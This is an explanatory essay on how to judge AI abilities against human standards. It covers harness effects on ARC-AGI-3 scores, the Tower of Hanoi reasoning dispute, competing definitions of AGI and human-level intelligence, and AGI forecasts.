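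### Failures with an outside cause

One form of this bias, auxiliary oversight, is to assume that a model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested. To test grammar, for example, researchers can show a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is the better English sentence. They can also skip the question and compare the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tried both methods and found that models often did better with the second method. The question requires an explicit judgement about grammar, which is a separate skill, so a four-year-old who always says "every child has" might fail it too.

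A comparison with people is unfair when only one side has to do the task without preparation. In one study, people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects across nested clauses, as in "The keys that the man near the doors is holding are rusty." Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

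A model may also fail because it has too little computation available. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can process its internal state repeatedly before it answers. In one question, someone making lamps out of glow sticks and jars has to buy larger jars because the "____ were too big". The model favoured "jars" after a few rounds of processing and "glow sticks" after more rounds, with no retraining in between.

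People could excuse any failure this way, so Millière and Rathkopf set two conditions. The outside factor has to make performance worse, and it has to be independent of the ability in question. Researchers can check the first condition by changing the factor and testing again, as they did in all three cases. The second depends on how the ability is defined, and people can disagree about that.

### Methods that are not human

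Millière and Rathkopf call the other form of the bias mechanistic chauvinism, which means dismissing a model's success because it reached the answer differently from a person. In their example, a model that had memorised a huge table of sums would not be competent at addition. A table covering every pair of numbers below 100,000 would need 10 billion entries and would still be useless for a six-digit number. But a model that had learned a general method would be competent, even if no person adds that way.

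Millière and Rathkopf also consider an objection close to the argument behind the ceiling claim. People are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and models learn from data that people produced, so human cognition may seem the only proper yardstick. They reply that human abilities are a good guide to what to look for first, but that a model should not have to match them to count as having an ability. We should test whether it has one by experiment. If we defined arithmetic as something only brains do, no experiment could show a computer doing it.

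Millière and Rathkopf propose combining behavioural tests with study of the model's internal workings. For addition, researchers could test a model on longer numbers than it saw in training, look for the part of the network that handles carrying, and switch that part off to see whether the sums go wrong. The results may change how they understand the ability and suggest new tests. Switching the part off matters because, as Millière and Rathkopf warn, researchers can also find a pattern inside a network that contributes little to what the model does. In practice, outsiders cannot inspect the internals of most leading models, so they have to rely mainly on behaviour.

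### Advice from research on babies and animals

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell suggests that AI researchers learn from psychologists who study babies and animals, who can't simply ask their subjects what they are thinking either. She gave this advice in a talk at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference and wrote it up in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*.

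Her best-known example is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1904 an official study concluded that his abilities were genuine, partly because he could perform without his trainer. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed when he could not see the questioner's face or when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans had been stopping when he saw small changes in the questioner's expression.

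Mitchell therefore advises researchers to think of other ways a system could have produced the right answers and run control experiments to rule them out. They should also vary the problems, investigate the mechanism, separate competence from performance, and study the errors. They should watch for their tendency to see human qualities in a machine, and publish results that don't support a hypothesis.

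Her own group followed some of this advice with ConceptARC, a set of simple coloured-grid puzzles. They asked people and three AI models to state the rule as well as produce the final grid. When their grids were right, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time and the models about 70%. The models received each grid as numbers that stood for colours, and in one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, Google's Gemini based its rule on the numbers themselves. When given pictures instead, the models sometimes stated the right rule but drew the wrong grid. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' ability when the grids were given as numbers and could understate it when they were given as pictures.

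Mitchell agrees with Millière and Rathkopf that a model's successes and failures can both mislead, and that researchers should ask how it gets its answers. They differ over what to suspect first, as their readings of one experiment show. In the original letter puzzles, the solver might see ABC change to ABE and have to change MNO in the same way, to MNQ. Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave people and GPT models versions with a shuffled alphabet. People did about as well as on the originals, but the models did much worse.

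Mitchell takes this as evidence that the models' ability to reason by analogy was not robust. Millière and Rathkopf are sympathetic to a reply from the researchers behind the original study, who argued that the shuffled version requires counting through an unfamiliar alphabet, which those models did badly without a tool such as a code interpreter. If so, the models' errors may have come from the counting rather than the analogy. Researchers could test this directly by giving the model each letter's position and seeing whether the gap closes. But Lewis and Mitchell mostly found the same pattern when they varied other puzzles, including analogies between stories, where counting is unlikely to explain the models' trouble.

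The two sides would probably also assess Gemini's use of the colour numbers differently. Mitchell treats an unintended rule as a warning, because a model that solves a puzzle differently from people may generalise in ways they don't expect. Millière and Rathkopf would want to know whether the rule works on new puzzles before criticising it for being strange. A rule based on arbitrary colour codes would fail as soon as someone changed the codes, so both sides should reach the same verdict in this case.

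### One model, two scores

Outside factors can still make a large difference to the strongest models. ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions a player needs relative to a human baseline. About 500 members of the public were tested, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it.

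To play, a model needs a harness, the surrounding software that determines which tools the model can use, what it can remember between requests and what happens when the record of the game gets too long. In September 2026, on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the model's results with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, which gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes, its best score was 62.7%. With the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, it scored 99.9%.

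Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none". The 99.9% run cost about $18,800, compared with $26,100 for the 62.7% run, presumably because the model did not have to keep working out the same game.

OpenAI had already argued that the official harness was lowering its models' scores. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra support the same conclusion.

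ARC Prize and OpenAI differ on which score counts. ARC Prize regards the Standard harness as the like-for-like comparison between companies' models, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI says that tests should use the settings its products use, so *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch announcement, gives the 99.9% score. ARC Prize now reports both results with separate labels.

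The 99.9% result seems to be better evidence of what GPT-6 Astra can do. The Provider Adapter supplied no rules, hints or game-playing tools, so the success seems to have come from the model. The 62.7% result partly measures how well the model performs without its earlier reasoning.

The Standard harness is better for ranking models, because a weaker model with a well-designed harness could beat a stronger one without one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to completing every level. It adds that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's score on that same harness, 62.7%, which is still a very large gain over Sol's.

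The human players could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, so a harness that discards the model's reasoning gives it a handicap they did not have. The players, however, had no scratch pad or code interpreter. ARC Prize also tried a third harness that let GPT-6 Astra write and run programs, and the model built a maze solver for one game. That result reflects the model and its tools together, as ARC Prize says, and would be a poor match for the human scores.

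### Eight disks

A dispute in 2025 was about many of the same issues. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models trained to reason at length before answering. They used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to rebuild the stack on another peg, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

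To move *n* disks, you move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk, then move the other *n* − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. That is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. A program checked every move, and an attempt failed if any move was illegal.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using extended reasoning, solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks almost every time and with eight almost never. On all four puzzles, the reasoning models beat ordinary ones at medium sizes, but accuracy fell to nearly zero for both as the puzzles grew. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write shorter reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method, so that they only had to carry it out, made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues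 concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

The most popular reply to the Apple paper was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Alex Lawsen wrote with the AI model Claude Opus. According to The Decoder, he later said that it was a joke and full of errors. But Kellogg (2025) observed in *Bluesky Thread* that some of the problems it describes in the Apple paper are real, so its arguments are worth considering one at a time.

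The best of them concerns the river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of actors and agents share a small boat. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the checking program counted every attempt at these versions as a failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirms that some instances were impossible. Shojaee and colleagues removed them from a revised version of their paper, but replied that models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and the solution for three pairs takes only 11 moves.

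Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of room to write. At about ten tokens per move, 12 disks need roughly 41,000 tokens, which fits within the models' limit of 64,000, but 13 need 82,000. This is a good reason to ignore results for 13 disks or more, as the revised paper does. The limit does not explain the failures at eight disks, which need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen suggested that models cut long answers short by choice, and quoted one model's output about stopping "to avoid making this too long". But with eight disks the first mistake typically came 40 or 50 moves in, which looks more like losing track than deciding to stop. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested the Tower of Hanoi with a limit of 30,000 tokens. No answer was cut off, and the limit was not the main obstacle.

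Something about the longer problem seems to have made each move less reliable, so the models' failures probably weren't just occasional slips compounding as in LeCun's formula. If the models slipped at a constant rate, their chance of solving eight disks would be about the square of their chance of solving seven, because eight disks take about twice as many moves. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus puts Claude's accuracy on seven disks at less than 80%. An accuracy of 80% on seven would imply about 64% on eight, and even 50% would imply about 25%, but Claude hardly ever solved eight.

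A detail in the Apple results supports this. Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12, even though the shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the entire solution for ten. If Claude was following the shortest solution both times, it failed at moves it had shown it could make. That is a performance failure by Millière and Rathkopf's definitions, but it is also a fault in the model's reasoning, because anyone applying the method consistently would make the same opening moves with 12 disks as with ten.

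Lawsen reported that several models did very well with 15 disks when he asked for a short program that prints the solution, which takes at least 32,767 moves. He ran only a few trials, and programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common online, so the models may have been recalling one. Shojaee and colleagues already had the answer and wanted to test the reasoning, so they ruled out such tools, just as a mathematics teacher bans software from an exam on integration. The researcher Lawrence Chan, quoted by The Decoder, asked why anyone should judge a language model by itself when chatbots come with a code interpreter. The disagreement over harnesses is much the same.

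### Whether human failure is an excuse

Another defence of the models is that many people also fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, Marcus credits this point to an anonymous account on X and accepts it as a weakness in the Apple paper's argument, but he answers that we invented computers to do what people do badly. He does not want an AGI to forget to "carry the one" (the slip behind Turing's wrong sum) just because people sometimes do. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, he adds that conventional programs already solve the puzzle without errors.

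Marcus and the models' defenders use different standards. The defenders argue that a person who fails the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks may still be able to reason, so the same failure doesn't prove that a model can't. Marcus argues that we can't trust the system with the job. Both could be right, but the defenders' argument gives no reason to trust a model with a long calculation.

Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's lead authors, told Marcus that the paper was making neither comparison. He said the models' failure to follow a method they were given showed that their process was "not logical and intelligent", and that the paper was not arguing that people have no limits. This appeals to a normative standard. The experiment only partly supports his claim, because someone can understand every step of a method and still make a mistake in 255 moves. The uneven openings with 10 and 12 disks are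 better evidence for his view.

### Which standard supports which conclusion

Comparing a model with people is the right way to test claims that it reasons like them. The comparison can show that the model does better or worse than a particular group, or makes the same mistakes. It can't show that either reasons well, since most people get some simple problems wrong. For the comparison to be fair, the model and the people need similar instructions, practice and memory aids. The result also depends on which people take the test.

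Testers can judge whether a model reasons soundly by using a normative standard, such as logic or the rules of a puzzle. They need varied problems and, where possible, a check on the steps, because one right answer is not enough. A good result shows that the model reasons soundly about problems of that kind, whether or not it reasons as a person would.

For deployment, the standard is whether a system is reliable enough for the particular use. That depends on how often errors occur, how much harm they do and whether anything catches them in time. The standard applies to the whole system, including any tools and human checks, and a system that is reliable enough for one job may be unsafe in another. Meeting it is not evidence of understanding, since a pocket calculator can be reliable without understanding arithmetic.

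Suppose a port has to move a stack of eight containers using three positions, without putting a heavier container on a lighter one. This is the Tower of Hanoi with weight in place of size. In a hypothetical trial, a model writes a correct list of moves 60% of the time, while crane operators given the same instructions and time do so 30% of the time.

The port can say that the model beats its operators at this task. If the model and the operators make mistakes at different points, that is some evidence that they work differently. But four in ten of the model's lists are wrong by the rules of the puzzle, even though the operators score lower. The correct lists don't establish sound reasoning until the model also succeeds from unfamiliar starting positions, where a memorised solution wouldn't help.

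If the port can accept a failure in one job out of 5,000, the model is far too unreliable to use by itself. But the port could add a program that rejects any list with an illegal move and runs the model again, for up to ten attempts in total. If the attempts are independent, all ten will fail only about once in 9,500 jobs (0.4¹⁰), and when they do, the crane stays still. The port could therefore safely use a model whose reasoning is often unsound, although a short conventional program would solve the puzzle every time.

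## Human level as a goal and a forecast

Many AI companies have the vague goal of building a system as capable as a person in every area, which they call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Whether anyone has reached it, and when anyone might, depends on which people and tasks the definition refers to.

### Definitions that refer to people

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It uses ten broad abilities from a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed from over a century of test results. Each ability is worth up to 10%, and a total of 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but nothing for storing long-term memories, such as the plot of a film or a user's correction.

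The mathematics tasks stop at calculus and other standard topics, so a model that proves open conjectures gets the same 10% as one that can pass a calculus exam. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that 100% represents someone who has mastered all ten areas, which takes more than a degree, so many graduates would presumably fall short of AGI. They warn that the total can mislead, since a system with 90% but no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores.

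In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) examined nine earlier definitions of AGI and noted that many don't specify which tasks to test or which people to compare against. They replaced the single threshold with levels. An "Emerging" AGI equals or somewhat outperforms an unskilled person. A "Competent" AGI must reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert" the 90th and an "Exceptional" the 99th. A superintelligence outperforms everyone. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging.

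The percentiles cover only adults who have the relevant skill, which makes the levels more demanding than they sound. An average accountant is at the 50th percentile for accounting, but she probably can't read an X-ray or draft a patent. If most of the tasks are skilled work like this, no individual would qualify as a Competent AGI, although Morris and colleagues think that level best matches many earlier ideas of AGI.

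OpenAI's charter compares AI with a different group of people, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues place this definition at the Exceptional level. They object that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear economic value, and that a system could be capable of a job it isn't legally allowed to do.

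It is also unclear how many tasks a system must handle to count as general. Morris and colleagues class systems as either narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this and proposed five levels of generality instead. Their paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), includes a level that requires an agent to succeed at most human cognitive tasks, so human abilities define the range of tasks as well as the standard.

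Morris and colleagues require an AGI to perform as well as people, but not to think as people do. A later framework from Google, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), stays closer to human psychology by listing the important aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match.

### Whether human intelligence is general

All these definitions treat people as the example of general intelligence. Yann LeCun, who argues that language models' errors compound, thinks this is a mistake. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him saying that people think of themselves as general, "but it's simply an illusion". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

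LeCun and three co-authors have since made the argument in more detail in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, and that people mistake these abilities for the full range of possible abilities because they can't see their own blind spots. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, who would lose to a chess program that is not especially hard to write. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards.

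Carlsen is poor by the standards of chess programs, but programs are only one comparison group, and the best of them might look poor next to perfect play. The example is also about how well someone does one task, whereas generality is about how many tasks someone can do. A person who plays chess, cooks, drives and argues about politics has a wide range, even if they do all of these far from perfectly. Hassabis made a related point when he said it was amazing that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all.

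Carlsen's example does show that human adaptation has limits. He has specialised in chess about as far as a person can, and LeCun explains that people lack the memory to search through enough branching lines of play. Goldfeder and colleagues also mention echolocation, which many animals do far better than people, though some blind people have learned to find their way by clicking their tongues.

Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he claims that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and large AI models are approximately such systems. He bases this on the Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer with unlimited memory that can run any program.

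Taken literally, this claim is too strong. For any program that predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s from the digits so far, we can build a sequence by running the program at each step and writing down the opposite of what it predicts. A computer can produce this sequence, but the program will get every digit wrong, however long it runs. If a brain is roughly a computer, there is also a computable sequence that it would never learn to predict.

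Hassabis could reply that someone might teach the learner the rule, but following a program is much easier than finding one. A 1980s home computer with unlimited memory could run any program, and nobody would call it generally intelligent.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, real people have finite memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is true, but it is also true of computers. A rule that gives a yes or no for every combination of 100 yes-or-no facts may need a table with 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) entries, which no brain or computer could store. Nearly all rules of this kind have no pattern, so nobody would want to learn them. The fraction of all possible problems that a system can handle is therefore close to zero for every system, and can't be used to judge whether people are more general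 than a chess program.

Much of this dispute is about what "general" means. People are general in the sense that they can learn an unusually wide range of useful tasks, and Goldfeder and colleagues themselves describe human adaptability as incredible. If the word means able to learn every computable task, no person is general, and nothing we could build would be either. Psychologists use "general intelligence" in another sense, for whatever makes people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that the debate in AI has largely ignored their work.

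Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition based on a well-educated adult as inconsistent because it calls a human range of abilities general. But calling the standard something else would not make such an adult a better or worse benchmark. They reply that words matter when they describe the goal of a whole field, since researchers who think people are general may settle for imitating them.

The more substantive disagreement is whether the best AI systems will be specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues point to AlphaFold, a DeepMind program built to predict protein shapes, and doubt that a system that also folded laundry could match it. But GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, has proved mathematical statements that no person had proved. Goldfeder and colleagues could answer that many large models specialise internally by sending different queries to different parts of the network. Users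 would still have one system for many jobs, which is what most people who want a general AI hope for.

### A measure without people

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) offers a measure of intelligence that doesn't use human performance. Legg and Hutter started from experts' informal definitions of human intelligence, kept what these had in common, and expressed it mathematically. They summarize intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

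An agent here is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards. In one example from *Universal Intelligence*, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent earns a dollar if it correctly guesses how many will land heads. If the coins are fair, the agent should always guess one. If they are heavily biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess. Nearly any test, game or job can take this form.

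The measure adds up how well an agent does in every environment a computer could simulate:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Υ(*π*) is the intelligence of the agent *π*, and the sum runs over every computable environment *μ*. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which is at most 1. *K*(*μ*) measures the environment's complexity as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

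Suppose there were only two environments, one whose shortest program is 3 bits long and one whose shortest program is 5 bits long. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that expects a reward of 0.8 in the simpler environment and 0.4 in the other scores 0.1 + 0.0125 = 0.1125. An agent with the opposite rewards scores only 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.075, because the simpler environment has four times the weight.

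Legg and Hutter need some such weighting because infinitely many environments cannot all have equal weight. They favour simple ones because intelligent reasoners generally prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for *k* = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for *k* = 5. Intelligence tests treat 10 as the right answer, although both answers are consistent with the first four numbers.

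No computer can calculate this measure exactly. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) explains this using the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Suppose we find a 100-bit program that produces an environment. To show that *K* is 100, we have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those will still be running, and we have no general way to know whether they will eventually produce the environment or run forever. So even if we keep finding shorter programs, we can't always tell when we have found the shortest.

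Researchers have tried to get around this. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) attempts to estimate the score, and *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests giving more weight to environments that a computer can simulate quickly rather than to those with the shortest programs.

A more awkward problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Someone could design a language in which a one-bit program produces tic-tac-toe and every other environment needs a very long program. Tic-tac-toe would then have a weight of 1/2 and everything else almost none. Hibbard proved that for any environment, some language makes an agent's score practically equal to half its reward in that environment. Choosing the simplest possible machine to run the programs might prevent such tricks, but the score would still depend on a choice that people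 make before they test anything.

A high score also might not indicate practical ability. The agent with the highest possible score, a theoretical system called AIXI, starts with no knowledge of our world. Hibbard remarks that you would not want to ride in a car it was driving. Google's self-driving system would score lower across environments in general but drive much better.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose measuring how quickly a system learns new tasks. This is far more practical and avoids an endless list of skills to test. But testers would still have to decide which tasks to use, how well a system has to do them, and whether to count hours, examples or computing costs. A model that needs ten examples and a month of computing can be faster than its rival if testers count examples, but slower if they count hours. Testers also have to allow for what a system already knows, because one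 already trained on a task will seem to learn it instantly.

Goldfeder and colleagues call their goal Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence and define it partly as the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do. They object to benchmarking progress against human intelligence, but testing whether a system meets this condition would require a human baseline. The definition also covers useful tasks beyond human ability, though they leave open what counts as useful.

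### Whether AI has already reached human level

In February 2026, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they started from the premise that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. Erika Johnson, writing for their university, explains that they do not require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no person has achieved either, and that they do not require a humanlike way of thinking.

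They sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest is ordinary conversation, where they cite the Turing test that GPT-4.5 passed. The next is expert performance, such as a gold medal at an olympiad and PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any people achieve. They argue that current models have reached the lower two, and that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

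This argument works against critics who expect more of AI than of any individual person, but it is less convincing about what the evidence shows. The Turing test mostly measures how human a model seems, and an olympiad medal or a pass in the bar exam may be weaker evidence about a model than about a person.

Several replies concern the definition. In a comment on Daily Nous, Daniel Story points out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what people can do, then dismiss the demand for a body as a bias towards humans. If controlling a body is one of the things people can do, their own definition seems to count it. They could avoid this problem by limiting the definition to non-physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues do. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term many people use for something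 more specific.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuse those who say AGI has arrived of changing the term's meaning, which was flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. They argue that high test scores are weak evidence of such competence because developers can train models for the tests. They also cite a study in which models and people often gave news sources the same ratings, but the models stayed confident when thin evidence made people hold back. The study illustrates that similar answers need not come from similar reasoning.

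Quattrociocchi and colleagues' treatment of mathematics now looks weaker. They say that AI's solutions to Erdős problems mostly recombine known techniques, and that some of those problems had stayed open only because few people had looked at them. But Bloom chose his list of 68 partly to exclude unimportant problems, and GPT-6 Astra still solved some of the problems on it.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to inferring intelligence from behaviour alone. In principle, a huge table with a stored reply to every possible message could pass any typed test without being intelligent. He is right that giving good answers doesn't make something intelligent by definition. But no such table could fit in the universe, so a model that answers new questions well must be doing something other than looking up stored replies. Maudlin replies that language models prove an unintelligent system can give good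 answers without being that big, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

He has a stronger argument about background knowledge. We know that other people have brains like ours, so we reasonably infer that they produced an answer much as we would. We don't know this about a model, so the same answer is weaker evidence of how the model produced it.

Vannacci (2026) goes further in *AI and the human mind*. He argues that token prediction completely explains what language models do, so we have no reason to add intelligence to the explanation. To show that a system is intelligent, he says, we would need behaviour that its known mechanism can't fully explain. But by this test, people would stop being intelligent if neuroscientists ever fully explained the brain. Explaining how a system does something doesn't show that it can't do it, just as describing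 a calculator's circuits doesn't show that it can't add.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that people who say AGI has arrived often mistake broad performance for agency or humanlike understanding, while people who cite token prediction as proof that models understand nothing make the reverse mistake. The first criticism only partly applies to Chen and colleagues, who say explicitly that intelligence doesn't require a system to set its own goals.

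Much of the disagreement disappears once we settle on a definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that the systems tested in 2025 fail the well-educated-adult definition, which requires parity in every area, because their abilities are too uneven. Chen and colleagues don't require parity in every area. Some people with profound amnesia have normal IQ scores but would score close to zero for storing new memories on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues use. They would fall short of 100% overall, yet few of us would say that they lack general intelligence. The scale still identifies a real weakness in models, because an assistant that forgets every correction is hard to work with.

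### Levelling off near human ability

People who use human ability as the yardstick often expect progress to slow as models approach it. One test of this is Tier 4, the hardest part of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. When it launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% fourteen months later, and that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish the strongest models.

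The two scores come from different sets of problems, 50 at launch and 43 after the revision. But the errors that Epoch AI addressed in its revision can't explain most of the change. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems were faulty, the figure for FrontierMath as a whole, and the best model of July 2025 had really solved all the faulty ones, it would have scored only about 50%.

The scores show no sign of a pause at human level, though nobody has shown exactly where that level is. The problems come from many areas of mathematics, and a specialist in one area might solve very few problems from the others. The test also doesn't show that a model can go beyond all mathematicians, since somebody already knew the answers. The open problems that GPT-6 Astra has solved are better evidence that a model can.

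Tests can also make AI progress appear to level off. Test scores can't exceed 100%, and people often score close to that on tests that researchers designed around human abilities. Models' scores on such a test will rise steeply and then flatten just above the human score, even if the models' abilities keep growing at the same rate.

The expectation is more plausible for work that only people can judge, because the feedback may be no better than the judges. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly.

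Two papers are a very small sample, and people who have answered a question themselves may judge other answers harshly. A useful comparison would be how often they would reject the work of a capable graduate student given the same question and amount of time. The result shows that these agents fell short in mid-2026, but one measurement can't show that progress has levelled off. A score of 5% on Tier 4 could also have looked like a limit in July 2025.

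### Human level as a single point

People differ a great deal in ability, so there is no single human level for AI to reach, though forecasters often ask when it will get there. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) argues that cognitive abilities vary by degrees and are uneven even among people, so it is a misconception to treat thinking as something a system either does at a human level or doesn't do at all. A model might pass the average adult at some task years before it passes the best specialist.

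Models' abilities are uneven too. On the scale Hendrycks and colleagues use, GPT-5 matched a well-educated adult in mathematics but had made no progress in storing memories. Kirgis and colleagues found a similar split within research. Their agents could build and run a project's experiments but could not produce a result that the original researchers would accept. The answer to whether AI has reached human level at research therefore differs from one part of the job to another.

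Suppose, with invented dates, that AI matches a well-educated adult at one of the ten abilities each year from 2023 to 2032, starting with mathematics. Someone who cares mainly about mathematics might date human-level AI to 2023, and someone who wants a majority of the abilities would say 2028. The definition that requires all ten gives 2032, but by then the system has had nine years to improve at the first ability. An AI that has just caught up with people at everything will therefore probably be far ahead of them at many things, and there may never be a time when AI is about as capable as a person overall.

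### What is hard for people

Tasks that are easy for people can be hard for machines, and vice versa, contrary to another common expectation. LeCun and his co-authors cite a well-known example, Moravec's paradox. Computers learned to play chess well decades ago, but walking through a cluttered room, which a cat does easily, is still hard for robots. The usual explanation is that movement and perception improved over a very long period of evolution, so they feel easy to us even though they require a lot of computation.

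Language models show a similar pattern, even though they have no bodies. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* asks how a system that beats people at advanced mathematics can sometimes fail at elementary-school problems. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics, including calculus, but none for visual reasoning (which included recognising a rotated shape) or for tasks like tracing a path through a maze, which most adults would find much easier than calculus.

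The expectation is more reliable within a single field. In METR's measurements, software tasks that take people longer are generally harder for models too, and a model that can't solve an easy algebra problem probably won't solve a hard one. It is a mistake to apply the ranking across fields and conclude that a system that can do research mathematics must be able to remember what a colleague told it last week.

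The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested fit neither pattern neatly. They completed engineering work that takes skilled people a long time, but they failed to produce a finding that experts accept, which is also hard for people. Difficulty for people was therefore a good guide to how the agents would do at the research but not at the engineering. One possible reason is that a program can check whether code runs, but there is no similarly simple way to check whether a finding is worth having.

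### How wording moves a forecast

Since human level has no agreed meaning, forecasts of it depend heavily on how the question defines it. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) used a demanding definition, under which an AGI had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In April and May 2026, its panel of experts gave an 80% chance that most of them would agree AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, their median date is 2050. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, gave 2047.

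Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has two questions about general AI. The "weakly general AI" question requires one system that can pass a typed Turing test, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT and learn an old Atari game, among other things. The requirements for the "first general AI system" include passing a longer Turing test and assembling a model car. The table shows the median forecasts listed on the site in July 2026 beside the institute's.

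| Forecasters | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, about 1,800 people | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 people | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
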